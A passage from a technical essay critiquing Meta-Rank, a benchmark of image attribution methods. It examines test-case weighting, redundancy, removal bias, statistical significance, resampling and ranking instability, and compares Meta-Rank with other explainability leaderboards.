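Ten of the 26 cases (38%) use aerial and satellite pictures (NWPU-RESISC45). A method that beat another in all ten would need only four wins in the other 16 to win a majority of the cases.

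Duan and colleagues don't explain why they chose these 13 combinations, but they may have done so partly to save computing time. They used pretrained networks for ImageNet and Places-365 and trained the others themselves. NWPU-RESISC45 is the smallest of the four datasets, with 25,200 training images, a third as many as Food-101, so an extra network takes the least computing time to train there. That would be a sensible reason to add networks, but it is unrelated to how often people need to explain a classifier of satellite pictures.

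The empty cells also make some results impossible to interpret. If a method does badly with DenseNet-121, we can't tell whether the network or the aerial pictures caused it, because DenseNet-121 appears with no other dataset.

All six models are convolutional networks. Duan and colleagues left out vision transformers because most attribution methods are designed for convolutional networks and can't be applied directly to transformers. Excluding them keeps the comparison fair, since every method runs in every case, but it means the leaderboard provides no evidence about transformers.

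### Equal votes for whom?

We can change the balance without running any new tests. We give each test case a weight, make the weights add up to 1, and define the win fraction as the total weight of the cases that a method wins. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Meta-Rank gives every case the same weight, 1/26 or 3.8%. If we wanted the four datasets to count equally, the weights would be:

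| Dataset | Cases | Share of the vote now | Weight of one case now | Weight of one case if datasets count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 10 | 38% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Food-101 | 6 | 23% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 6 | 23% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Places-365 | 4 | 15% | 3.8% | 6.3% |

If each dataset had equal weight, a case from Places-365 would count two and a half times as much as one from NWPU-RESISC45, which is enough to reverse a close result. Suppose the 15 wins in the invented 15–11 record were all ten cases on NWPU-RESISC45, two of six on Food-101, two of six on ImageNet, and one of four on Places-365. Equal weighting would lower the win fraction from 58% to 48% and the log-odds from 0.31 to −0.08. Input×Gradient's published lead over Integrated Gradients is about what a 15–11 record would produce, so its first place could depend on how the datasets are weighted.

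Weighting the datasets equally isn't neutral either, because we might just as well want the six models to have equal weight. The present grid doesn't allow both. If the models had equal weight, EfficientNet-b2 and DenseNet-121 would get a sixth each, and both appear only on NWPU-RESISC45, so that dataset would need at least a third of the total weight. Equal weights for datasets would give it only a quarter. Meeting both conditions would require testing more of the missing model-dataset pairs.

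The two removal orders have equal weight, with 13 cases each, but averaging them can hide a real difference. A method that beats another in every MoRF case and loses to it in every LeRF case has a win fraction of 50%, the same as a method that wins half the cases under each order. Someone who wants to find the few pixels that determine the output should choose the method that wins every MoRF case, but the combined figure shows the two methods as tied.

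*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* argues that evaluators should set the weights to suit their purpose. Readers could easily do this for Meta-Rank if Duan and colleagues published the ranking for each test case.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Uneven representation distorts averaged results most when some of the test cases are near-copies of each other. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three systems, here called R, S and T, in which the last task is a slight variation on task 3.

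| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| S | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| T | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

The extra task moves R from first to last and T from last to first, although it tests almost nothing new. Converting the scores to rankings reduces the effect but doesn't prevent it. On the original three tasks, R beats both S and T by 2 to 1. Adding the near-copy ties every pair at 2–2, and adding a second would put T first.

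The clearest example of redundant test cases for Meta-Rank is the four checkpoints of ResNet-18 on NWPU-RESISC45, which produced nearly the same rankings. If Duan and colleagues had counted them as separate models, this one training run would have supplied eight of 32 cases instead of two of 26. The six extra cases would have made the benchmark look larger and more thorough while adding hardly any information.

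They avoided this, and most of the 26 cases don't look like copies, since few of the correlations between rankings were strong. But some still overlap. The five networks trained on NWPU-RESISC45 saw the same training pictures, and each MoRF case uses the same attribution maps as a LeRF case. The 26 cases therefore probably contain less evidence than 26 unrelated ones would, but we can't say how much less without the full rankings.

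*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* suggests counting how many different rankings the tasks produce as a quick check. Ranking eight game-playing programs on each of 54 Atari games gave 54 different rankings, which surprised the researchers because most of the programs were variants of one design. However, this check detects only identical rankings, since swapping two adjacent programs makes a ranking count as different.

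The data in the same study included two protocols for varying how a game starts, one using a period of inaction and the other using moves taken from human players. All nine voting rules that the researchers tried gave the same leaderboard under both. Combining the two protocols would have doubled the number of votes without changing the result. MoRF and LeRF, however, often rank attribution methods differently, so including both gives Meta-Rank more information.

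### Letting a game set the weights

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a method that ignores redundant tasks automatically, so that nobody has to decide which ones to keep. Their method, Nash averaging, finds the weights by solving an imaginary game:

1. Put all the scores on the same scale.
2. Let one player choose a mix of systems, aiming for the highest average score.
3. Let the other player choose a mix of tasks, aiming for the lowest.
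4. Find an equilibrium, a pair of mixes that neither player can improve by changing only their own. If there are several, take the most evenly spread one.
5. Rate each system by its average score over the second player's mix of tasks.

If we apply this to the first three tasks in the table, treating the scores as already on one scale, the second player puts 70% of the weight on task 1, 30% on task 3, and nothing on task 2. R and T tie at 85.06, and S follows at 85. Adding the near-copy of task 3 changes none of these ratings, because the second player gives it no weight. An exact copy would share the 30% with the original. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that exact copies never affect the ratings.

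But the calculation also gives no weight to task 2, which isn't a copy of any other task. The second player can do better without it, so R's best result doesn't count.

The same thing happens with real data. When *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applied Nash averaging to the eight programs and 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight, and four programs tied for first. Adding a human player and a program that moves at random produced a different four-way tie. Four games again received all the weight, but only one of them was the same as before. On eight tasks for language models, two tasks received all the weight, with 86.5% going to the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first.

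*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* also objects that a method that ignores copies gives users no way to mark one task as more important than another. Balduzzi and colleagues admit that Nash averaging takes control away from the user and is only as good as the data. When they used it to rank 20 competitors on 54 Atari games, human players tied with the best programs, which supports their concern about unbalanced tests. They suggest that programs had seemed better than humans because the collection contains too many games that suit programs.

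The idea has remained attractive as the number of tests has grown. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) says that a method unaffected by duplicate tests would let people comparing language models include every available test without first working out which ones overlap.

Nash averaging would be a poor replacement for Meta-Rank's equal weights. It needs scores on a common scale, which areas from different classifiers don't have. We could use each method's position in each ranking as its score, but the result would measure performance on the mix of cases hardest for the leading methods, and a handful of cases might decide it. Balduzzi and colleagues have another version for competitors that play each other directly, which starts from the same log-odds as Meta-Rank. That version is unaffected by copied competitors but not by copied test cases, because the win fractions it uses already count every case.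 Grouping similar cases by hand and giving each group one vote is less elegant, but readers can see what it does.

### Does removal bias average out?

All 26 test cases remove pixels, so a network's reaction to the removal itself, which Duan and colleagues call missingness bias, can affect every ranking. They believe a more diverse set of test cases makes this bias "more neutralized".

Whether they are right depends on how much of the bias is the same in every case. We can write the measured advantage of one method over another in a test case as

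true advantage + shared bias + error specific to the case

If we average over many cases, the errors specific to each case tend to cancel, because some favour one method and some the other. The bias shared by all the cases stays the same size however many we add.

Suppose two methods are equally good, but a bias shared by all the cases favours the first by half the typical size of the errors specific to each case. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, the first method has a 69% chance of winning each case. Its chance of winning a majority is 64% with four cases and about 97% with 26, so adding cases makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

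Some of the bias varies from case to case, as Nieradzik and colleagues' dummy maps suggest, but there is also evidence that some of it is shared. Blurring the attribution maps improved the score in about 95% of Song and colleagues' comparisons under ROAR and ROAD, and averaging will not cancel a bias that points the same way so often. If plain removal had the same bias, Meta-Rank would rank a blurred map far above the original, with log-odds of nearly 3.

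The choice of networks may add to the shared bias. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that blacking out pixels can distort the results, and that transformers allow a more natural kind of removal. A transformer processes a picture as separate patches, so researchers can leave some out without having to fill the gap. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows several partly masked pictures that a ResNet-50 assigned to plausible but wrong categories. Vision transformers classified the same pictures correctly when the researchers dropped the masked patches. These examples don't establish an error rate, but they suggest that adding transformers to the grid would vary the bias more than adding another convolutional network. However, dropping whole patches can't test whether a method ranks the pixels within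 a patch correctly.

Adding ROAR to the grid would also vary the bias, but it would introduce a different fault. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that a sound test must change neither the model nor the kind of input it receives. Plain removal changes the kind of input, while ROAR changes the model by retraining it on damaged images.

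Yang and colleagues use planted evidence instead. They train a network on altered pictures until a small trigger pattern controls its prediction, so they know which pixels matter. They take a picture with the trigger, restore pixels from the clean version in the order the attribution map ranks them, and measure the effect. The test covers only one artificial kind of evidence, and a method that finds triggers may do worse on birds or buildings. But its errors should be largely unrelated to those of pixel removal, so we might learn more from a few such cases than from many more removal tests.

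### Do the top three methods share an advantage?

In Duan and colleagues' formulas, the three best methods on Meta-Rank's leaderboard all depend directly on a pixel's value (Input×Gradient) or on its difference from a reference (Integrated Gradients and DeepLift), which could give them an advantage under plain removal. Overwriting a pixel changes it by its difference from the filling, so if the filling matches the reference, the formula already includes the size of that change. These methods would then tend to rank the pixels that change most at the top, which speeds up the fall in accuracy under MoRF and slows it under LeRF. Averaging couldn't remove this advantage, because it would apply to all 26 cases. This is still a hypothesis, because Picard and colleagues' proof that zero filling favours Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients covers only linear models, and Duan and colleagues don't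 name their filling.

Whether to call a protocol biased also depends on what people want to know. Replacing pixels with zeros fairly tests how much of the output each pixel supplies. It is biased only against methods that measure something else, such as how sensitive the output is to a small change.

The leaderboard itself gives only weak support for the hypothesis. LRP's formula also multiplies by the pixel's value, yet LRP came fifth. If four of the eight methods have this feature, a random order would put three of them in the top three places 7% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because we noticed the shared feature only after seeing the ranking.

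The results with ROAD are more suggestive. ROAD fills each gap from the neighbouring pixels, so a bright pixel in a bright area hardly changes, and the size of the change no longer matches the factor in the formulas. With ROAD, accuracy for many methods fell faster under LeRF than under MoRF. Duan and colleagues name three of these methods, and those three are the top three on the leaderboard.

Duan and colleagues take this as a fault of ROAD, but methods that had lost an unfair advantage could also do badly. Neither explanation is complete. Losing an advantage should bring the MoRF and LeRF curves closer together, but it wouldn't normally reverse them. The signs of the scores might explain the reversal. All three methods can give a pixel a negative score, meaning the pixel counts against the label. If LeRF removes the most negative pixels first, it starts with pixels that strongly affect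 the output instead of ones that don't matter. Accuracy could then fall quickly. The paper doesn't specify whether the order uses the signed scores or only their size.

Duan and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the 26 cases with several fillings, such as zeros, noise and blur, and comparing the leaderboards. They could reuse all the attribution maps, so the only extra computation would be running the classifiers on the additional damaged images. If the same three methods led every time, that would count against the hypothesis.

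### The settings of the test belong to the grid too

A filling is only one of the choices that a removal test requires, and researchers usually make each choice once, following earlier papers. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how much can depend on them. They compared LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions from the network's outputs on many partly masked copies of the image. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they changed only the filling:

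| Method | Area with random noise | Area with blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

This is a MoRF test, so a smaller area is better. Saliency is best with noise and second with blur, while LRP is last with noise and first with blur. Both fillings are common in the literature, so a researcher could report either result without seeming unusual.

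Using the same filling everywhere doesn't solve the problem, because its effect can vary between datasets. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that overwriting pixels with zeros may work on natural photographs but is unsuitable for images with a black background, where it could leave the network's output unchanged.

They then asked how far someone could push the results by deliberately choosing settings. They began with a "feasible set" of 18 combinations of settings that other researchers would accept. These combined three fillings (blur and two kinds of random noise), three step sizes (the number of pixels removed at a time), and the choice of whether to rescale the attribution scores.

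Their first procedure, intra-manipulation, picks the setting that gives one method its best score. On MNIST, this reduced Saliency's area from 20.23 to 6.80. The second, inter-manipulation, picks the setting that most favours one method over the others, by comparing its score with the sum of its rivals' scores. The table shows which method had the smallest area each time:

| Dataset | Standard settings | Settings chosen to favour LRP | To favour Saliency | To favour KernelSHAP |
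|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On the X-rays, the procedure could make any of the three methods rank first. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency ranked first whichever method the procedure was meant to favor, though the ImageNet results come from only 100 images.

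Some of the large changes in area are probably changes of scale, which don't affect a benchmark that uses rankings. When Wickstrøm and colleagues chose settings to favour Saliency on MNIST, all three areas roughly doubled, but the order of the methods didn't change. Saliency's lead over LRP also doubled, from about 5 to 10. We would expect this if the area were a sum over the points on the curve and halving the step size doubled the number of points.

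For the same reason, the search may have missed some changes in the methods' order. It selects settings that give large gaps in area, so it can select a setting that makes all the areas larger over one that puts the chosen method first.

### Averaging over the settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues avoid choosing a single setting by ranking the methods under every setting in the feasible set and averaging the results into a Mean Resilience Rank (MRR). In each setting, the method with the lowest score gets 0, the next gets 1, and so on. They divide these numbers by the number of methods and take the mean across settings. With three methods and a score for which lower is better, an MRR of 0 means that a method always came first, and 0.67 means that it always came last.

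This is the average rank in another form, with settings in place of test cases. Over all four datasets, the results were:

| Method | MRR | Equivalent average rank |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.29 | 1.87 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.31 | 1.93 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 2.23 |

Saliency now comes last, although it led on three of the four datasets under the standard settings, so running only those settings would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion. On FashionMNIST, KernelSHAP had the best MRR, 0.22, although it didn't come first in any of the four comparisons in the previous table. A value that low is possible only if it came first in some of the other settings, so the search missed changes in order.

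The small gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is not very reliable, partly because the published figures contain at least one error. The three MRRs for a dataset must add up to 1, but those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91.

Wickstrøm and colleagues list several limits of MRR. The computation it requires grows quickly with the number of settings, and the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Averaging over datasets can hide the results on a single dataset, so they recommend reporting each one separately. Someone must also still choose the feasible set, and they warn that a bad choice could make manipulation easier.

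Even their own feasible set favours one kind of setting. Two of the three fillings are random noise and only one is blur, so noise gets two thirds of the weight. In the MNIST comparison above, Saliency ranked first with noise and LRP ranked first with blur. Treating the two kinds of noise as one filling, or adding a second kind of blur, would probably help LRP there. The choice to rescale the scores is a less harmful kind of duplication. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the pixels unless it also removes the signs, so including this choice may just count every combination of the other settings twice, which leaves the average the same.

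Meta-Rank covers 13 combinations of dataset and network and both removal orders, but uses only one removal procedure. MRR, from Wickstrøm and colleagues, covers only four combinations of dataset and network, always removes the most relevant pixels first, and varies the rest of the procedure. Running all 18 MRR settings on each of Meta-Rank's 26 cases would produce 468 rankings, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a change in the filling of removed pixels compared with a change of network.

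## How easily would the order change with other test cases or other competing methods?

Duan and colleagues give Meta-Rank's scores to four decimal places but no margin of error, so the leaderboard doesn't show which gaps would survive a small change in the benchmark. We can still work out some effects of such a change from the published scores if we again assume the least-squares formula with natural logarithms. The calculations with Meta-Rank's scores below are not from the paper.

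### Reversing a single result

LRP is in fifth place, only 0.0351 ahead of Guided Backpropagation. Suppose LRP finished just ahead of Guided Backpropagation in one of the 26 test cases, and a new sample of images reversed the two. LRP would then have one fewer win against Guided Backpropagation, which would lower its log-odds by at least 0.154 (the change from 14–12 to 13–13). A method's score is its total log-odds divided by eight, so LRP would lose at least 0.0193 and Guided Backpropagation would gain the same amount. The gap would shrink by at least 0.0385, more than its full size, so the two methods would change places.

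First place would change less easily, because Input×Gradient leads Integrated Gradients by 0.2464 and reversing that lead could take up to seven such swaps between the two.

But a method can fall several places in one test case. If Input×Gradient dropped from first to last in a single case, it would lose a win against each of the other seven methods, and its lead would shrink by at least 0.154. Two such drops would put Integrated Gradients ahead. One would be enough if Input×Gradient had beaten Deconvolution in all 26 cases, because going from 26 wins to 25 lowers the log-odds so much.

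### The Friedman test and the critical difference

Standard statistical tests can check whether differences in average rank are larger than chance would produce. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) presents two of them for comparing classifiers, and the same calculations work for attribution methods.

The Friedman test starts from the hypothesis that all the methods are equally good. Their average ranks should then all be close to the middle, which is (k + 1)/2 for k methods. With N test cases, the test statistic is

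12N/(k(k + 1)) × (sum of the squared average ranks − k(k + 1)²/4)

In the four-method example, the average ranks over 20 cases are 2.00, 2.05, 2.75 and 3.20. Their squares add up to 26.005, so the statistic is 12 × (26.005 − 25) = 12.06. If the methods were equally good, it would exceed 7.81 only about 5% of the time, so at least some of the four probably differ. (The 7.81 comes from an approximation that Demšar recommends for more than ten datasets and more than five methods, so it is rough here.)

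The Friedman test doesn't identify which methods differ. For that, Demšar recommends the Nemenyi test when every method is compared with every other. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

The number q grows with the number of methods, because a large gap is more likely to arise by chance when there are more pairs. At the 5% level it is 2.569 for four methods and 3.031 for eight. In the example, the critical difference is 1.05. A and B are both significantly better than C, but no other pair differs significantly. B's lead over A, which decides first place by average rank, is 0.05, about a twentieth of the critical difference.

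For Meta-Rank's eight methods, the critical difference is 2.06 places if the 26 test cases are independent and 2.91 if there are only 13 independent results.

The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because each MoRF case shares its images and attribution maps with a LeRF case. If the two removal orders always gave the same ranking, the 26 cases would count as 13 independent cases. The rankings sometimes differ, but even with a correlation of only 0.5, the 26 cases would count as about 17. The 13 combinations also share datasets and models, which lowers the number further.

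Duan and colleagues don't print the average ranks, but we can estimate them by converting the gaps between scores into win fractions and adding these up:

| Method | Estimated average rank |
|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 1.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.17 |
| DeepLift | 3.29 |
| Saliency | 4.77 |
| LRP | 5.00 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5.05 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 5.91 |
| Deconvolution | 7.88 |

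The true averages will differ from these estimates because the fitted scores don't reproduce the win fractions exactly. But if the estimates are roughly right, 15 of the 28 pairs of methods differ significantly with 26 independent cases, and only eight do with 13. In both scenarios, no method differs significantly from the one directly below it on the leaderboard, not even Guided Grad-CAM from Deconvolution. Input×Gradient is clearly better than the bottom four methods, but we can't distinguish it from Integrated Gradients or DeepLift, and with 13 cases its difference from Saliency narrowly misses significance.

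### Resampling the test cases

The bootstrap is a way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular sample. For Meta-Rank, it would work like this:

1. Draw 26 test cases at random from the existing 26, allowing repeats, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the leaderboard from the cases drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and record how often each method comes first, second and so on.

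In the four-method example, B's lead over A could easily reverse with other test cases. If we repeatedly draw 20 cases with replacement from the original 20, a normal approximation gives B a better average rank than A in about 53% of the draws and A a better one in about 41%, with ties in the rest.

This version treats every test case as independent. To allow for the overlap between MoRF and LeRF, we should draw 13 times with replacement from the 13 dataset-model combinations, keeping both removal orders together each time. That would show how much the ranking of methods depends on the combinations that Duan and colleagues ran. To find out whether the ranking would hold on a new kind of picture, we should draw whole datasets, because all the networks trained on one dataset may share its peculiarities.

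Meta-Rank has only four datasets. Drawing four times from them with replacement can produce just 35 different collections, and each dataset is missing from 32% of the resamples. The datasets contribute between four and ten cases each, so the size of the benchmark would also vary, from 16 to 40 cases. An interval calculated this way would be very crude, and it wouldn't account for kinds of pictures that none of the four datasets contains. Leaving out each dataset in turn and publishing the four resulting leaderboards would be more informative.

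Log-odds cause an additional problem that average ranks don't have. If one method beats another by 25–1, the single loss is absent from 36% of the ordinary bootstrap draws. In those draws the method wins every comparison and its log-odds are infinite, so the spread of the scores would depend heavily on the number that replaces infinity.

Resampling groups can also show how little data there is. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single language models, because successive versions of a model are closely related. With 22 models from a few developers, they estimated that 14% of the models could reach first place by average score on MMLU after training on at most five of its 57 subjects, with a 95% interval from 0% to 32%.

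### Removing a competitor

The order can also change when the test cases stay exactly the same. In the four-method example, removing either of the two weakest methods changes the winner under one of the rules:

| Methods compared | Leader by log-odds | Leader by average rank |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | A (0.74 to B's 0.55) | B (2.00 to A's 2.05) |
| Without C | B (0.37 to A's 0) | B (1.75 to A's 2.00) |
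| Without D | A (0.98 to B's 0.37) | A (1.55 to B's 1.75) |

A led by log-odds because of its results against C, while B led by average rank because of its results against D. The two rules give different winners with all four methods but the same winner once either C or D is removed, so the choice of competitors matters here at least as much as the choice of rule.

Each new method added to Meta-Rank can reorder the old ones, though Duan and colleagues count it as an advantage that any attribution method can be added at any time. LRP's total log-odds exceed Guided Backpropagation's by only 0.28 (the gap of 0.0351 times eight). Guided Backpropagation would always move ahead of LRP if it beat a new method in two more test cases than LRP did. Even a very bad new method could change which method ranks first. If Integrated Gradients beat it in all 26 cases and Input×Gradient beat it in only 24,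 Integrated Gradients would move into first place, because the log-odds value for winning all 26 cases must be at least 4.54.

### Adding weak copies

*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows with three examples that the Nemenyi test's result for two algorithms depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. This objection therefore applies to the critical differences above.

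In the first example, algorithms A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets, by the same margins, so there is no evidence that either is better. The example then adds three more algorithms. All three fall between A and B on the datasets where B wins. On the datasets where A wins, two of them beat both A and B, and the third loses to both. The average ranks of A and B are now 1.5 places apart, more than the critical difference of 1.4, so the test finds a significant difference between A and B even though each still beats the other on ten datasets.

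Adding methods can also make a real difference harder to detect. In a simulation where one algorithm was truly better than another, a test of just those two detected the difference 94% of the time. After the researchers added three much stronger algorithms, the Nemenyi-style comparison detected it less than 5% of the time. The added algorithms didn't change the difference in average rank between the original two, but they raised the threshold for calling it significant.

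The third example uses seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. Benavoli and colleagues compared two of them, naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, within every group of four classifiers that included both. The difference between the two was significant in seven of the ten groups.

They also describe how a researcher could exploit this, perhaps unintentionally, by testing a new algorithm alongside several weaker versions of itself and one rival. The new algorithm comes second when the rival wins, but when the new algorithm wins, its weaker versions may also beat the rival and push it into last place. If this happens with three weaker versions, and the new algorithm and the rival each win half the tests, their average ranks are 1.5 and 3.

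Meta-Rank is even more vulnerable to this, because a method is likely to beat a slightly worse copy of itself in every case. Suppose we added a copy of Integrated Gradients with a little noise in its maps, and the original beat the copy in all 26 cases. Integrated Gradients would gain at least 4.54 in total log-odds. Unless Input×Gradient beat the copy in at least 25 cases, Integrated Gradients would then overtake it, even though neither of these two leading methods had changed.

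Papers on attribution methods often introduce a method together with weaker variants that leave out one component or use a different setting. Entering all of these variants in a shared leaderboard would look thorough.

### Testing each pair on its own

Benavoli and colleagues recommend replacing the Nemenyi test with one that looks at a single pair of algorithms and ignores all the others. They suggest the Wilcoxon signed-rank test or the sign test. For naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.0002 whatever other classifiers are in the study.

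The sign test counts wins and calculates how often two equally good methods would produce a record at least as lopsided. The Wilcoxon test also uses the margins, ranking the differences between the two methods from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and comparing the total ranks of the differences favouring each method. This makes it better at detecting real differences, but it assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed and that a larger difference in one test case means more than a smaller one in another. Meta-Rank's networks start from very different accuracies, so the sign test is safer there.

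For a single pair chosen in advance, a method must win 19 of 26 independent cases for the sign test to find it significantly better at the 5% level. Testing all 28 pairs requires a correction for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 28, which raises the requirement to 22 wins. With the same correction and only 13 cases, such as the MoRF results alone, a method would have to win all 13.

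A win–loss record that isn't statistically significant isn't evidence that two methods are equal. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017), including Demšar, later argued for replacing significance tests with Bayesian analysis, which gives the probability that one method is better. For example, if one method wins 15 cases and loses 11, the sign test gives p = 0.56, which many readers would take to mean "no difference". A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every possible win fraction as equally likely gives a 78% probability that the first method wins more than half the time in the long run. That is more useful to someone who has to pick one of the two, although it still assumes that the 26 cases are independent and drawn from the kind the reader cares about.

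As with pairwise majority, though, the results of separate tests may not form a consistent order.

### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much adding models can change the order of a leaderboard. They studied 11 benchmarks that rank language models, code models and image generators by win rate, which gives the same order as average rank if there are no ties. For each benchmark, they ranked the top 20% of the models against one another, then searched the remaining 80% for the set of models that would change that order most if added.

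In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the list or more. On one test of the aesthetics of generated images, the search reversed 40% of the pairs. That benchmark has only 26 models, so the list of its top 20% has about five, and these changes are small in absolute terms. Half the length of the list is two places, and 40% of the pairs is four out of ten. The search also looked for the most disruptive set of newcomers it could find, and ordinary newcomers would usually change the order less.

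Zhang and Hardt compared this sensitivity with the diversity of each benchmark, which they define as 0 if all the tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.61 when sensitivity was measured by the share of reversed pairs and 0.50 when it was measured by the largest move. The relationship may be weaker among real benchmarks than these figures suggest. Zhang and Hardt's trend line also includes two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores. If the correlations include them too, these two extremes will have strongly influenced the figures.

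They found a closer relationship, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77, on seven benchmarks that average scores. They replaced some of the correct answers in these benchmarks' tasks with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on a task but should leave their order intact, so it works like reducing the task's weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the most diverse, some model could move by 45% of the list even when every task kept at least half of its original answers. Meta-Rank is protected against this kind of change because it uses only the order within each test case.

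Adding new methods could change the benchmark's order, and its test cases are fairly diverse. The estimated average ranks above give a diversity of about 0.34 on Zhang and Hardt's scale, compared with 0.16 for GLUE and 0.82 for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Duan and colleagues chose varied datasets and models on purpose, so some instability results from the design. Removing the variety would be a bad solution, because a benchmark that repeated one test case 26 times would have a perfectly stable order but would measure performance only on that case.

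Adding a single competitor can change the order of the others. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on each MMLU subject by their average position on accuracy, speed and length of output. When they added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 on world history, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third to fifth, behind two models it had previously beaten. They found flips like this in 44 of the 57 subjects. Such flips should be less common on Meta-Rank, because a newcomer has less influence over 26 test cases than over three rankings.

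### Tuning a method to the benchmark

Gordienko and colleagues' study of rigging keeps the competitors fixed and changes one model's training data instead. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else, which favours the cheater. On MMLU, the median number of subjects that a model would have to train on to reach first place was:

| Rule | Subjects needed, out of 57 |
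|---|---|
| Average score | 16 |
| Median score | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 |

Judged by the median, mean win rate is the hardest rule to rig here, as it was on BIG-Bench Hard. But the median describes a typical model, and cheating matters most near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of the models could reach first place under mean win rate by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.33% under pairwise majority. So a different rule may be the hardest for strong contenders to rig.

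Resisting this kind of cheating also conflicts with keeping the order stable when new methods are added. HELM, a large benchmark for language models, originally used mean win rate, but its 2025 version switched to average scores. According to Gordienko and colleagues, this was partly because win rates depend on which models are compared. By their measure, the switch made the leaderboard easier to rig with a few tasks.

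Most attribution methods are fixed formulas that run on an existing network, so they aren't trained on a benchmark, but a developer can adjust their settings after seeing the results. Integrated Gradients needs a reference image and a number of steps, SmoothGrad needs a noise level, and LRP has several rules for passing scores back. A developer could also blur the maps, which usually helped in Song and colleagues' tests.

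The numbers for language models therefore carry over only in part. Training on the answers to one task is assumed to help only on that task, so requiring gains on many tasks makes cheating harder. But a new reference image or a blur applies to all 26 test cases at once. If it scores better under plain removal in nearly every case, a developer can get the broad improvement needed for a better average rank with a single change. The high threshold protects mainly against settings that the developer picks separately for each network or dataset.

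A method can also score higher by luck if its developer tries many settings. Suppose a developer tries ten settings, all exactly as good as a rival method, and their results are independent. The best of the ten would beat the rival in about 17 of 26 cases on average. Real settings produce similar maps, so the advantage would be smaller, but not zero. Entering all ten would raise the winner's score further, because the other nine would act as weak copies of it. A benchmark could prevent most of this by accepting one version of each method, with its settings fixed in advance, and checking it on test cases that the developer hasn't seen.

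## Do the published leaderboards agree with one another?

Meta-Rank puts Input×Gradient first, but three other benchmarks that combine many rankings favor different methods. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods, and recommends starting with Expected Gradients. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on models that read documents and favors Occlusion. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues, 2026) applies LATEC's approach to a single medical model and favors Integrated Gradients and DeepLift.

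| | Meta-Rank | LATEC | DocXEval | Head-and-neck study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 8 | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Inputs | Photographs, aerial pictures | Images, 3D volumes, point clouds | Documents | CT and PET scans |
| Datasets | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Networks | 6 convolutional | 6 convolutional, 3 transformers | 4 transformers | 1 convolutional |
| Metrics | 2 | 20 | 17 | 24 |
| Combining rule | Log-odds over 26 test cases | Mean rank over metrics | Mean rank over 32 dataset-model settings | Mean rank over metrics |
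| Leader | Input×Gradient | Expected Gradients | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients and DeepLift |

Meta-Rank includes neither Expected Gradients nor Occlusion. Expected Gradients works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many reference inputs instead of requiring the user to choose one. Occlusion slides a window over the input, replaces the values inside it and records how the output changes.

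### How LATEC builds its rankings

Eleven of LATEC's 20 metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (whether the map stays the same when the input changes slightly), and three measure complexity (whether the map concentrates on a few features).

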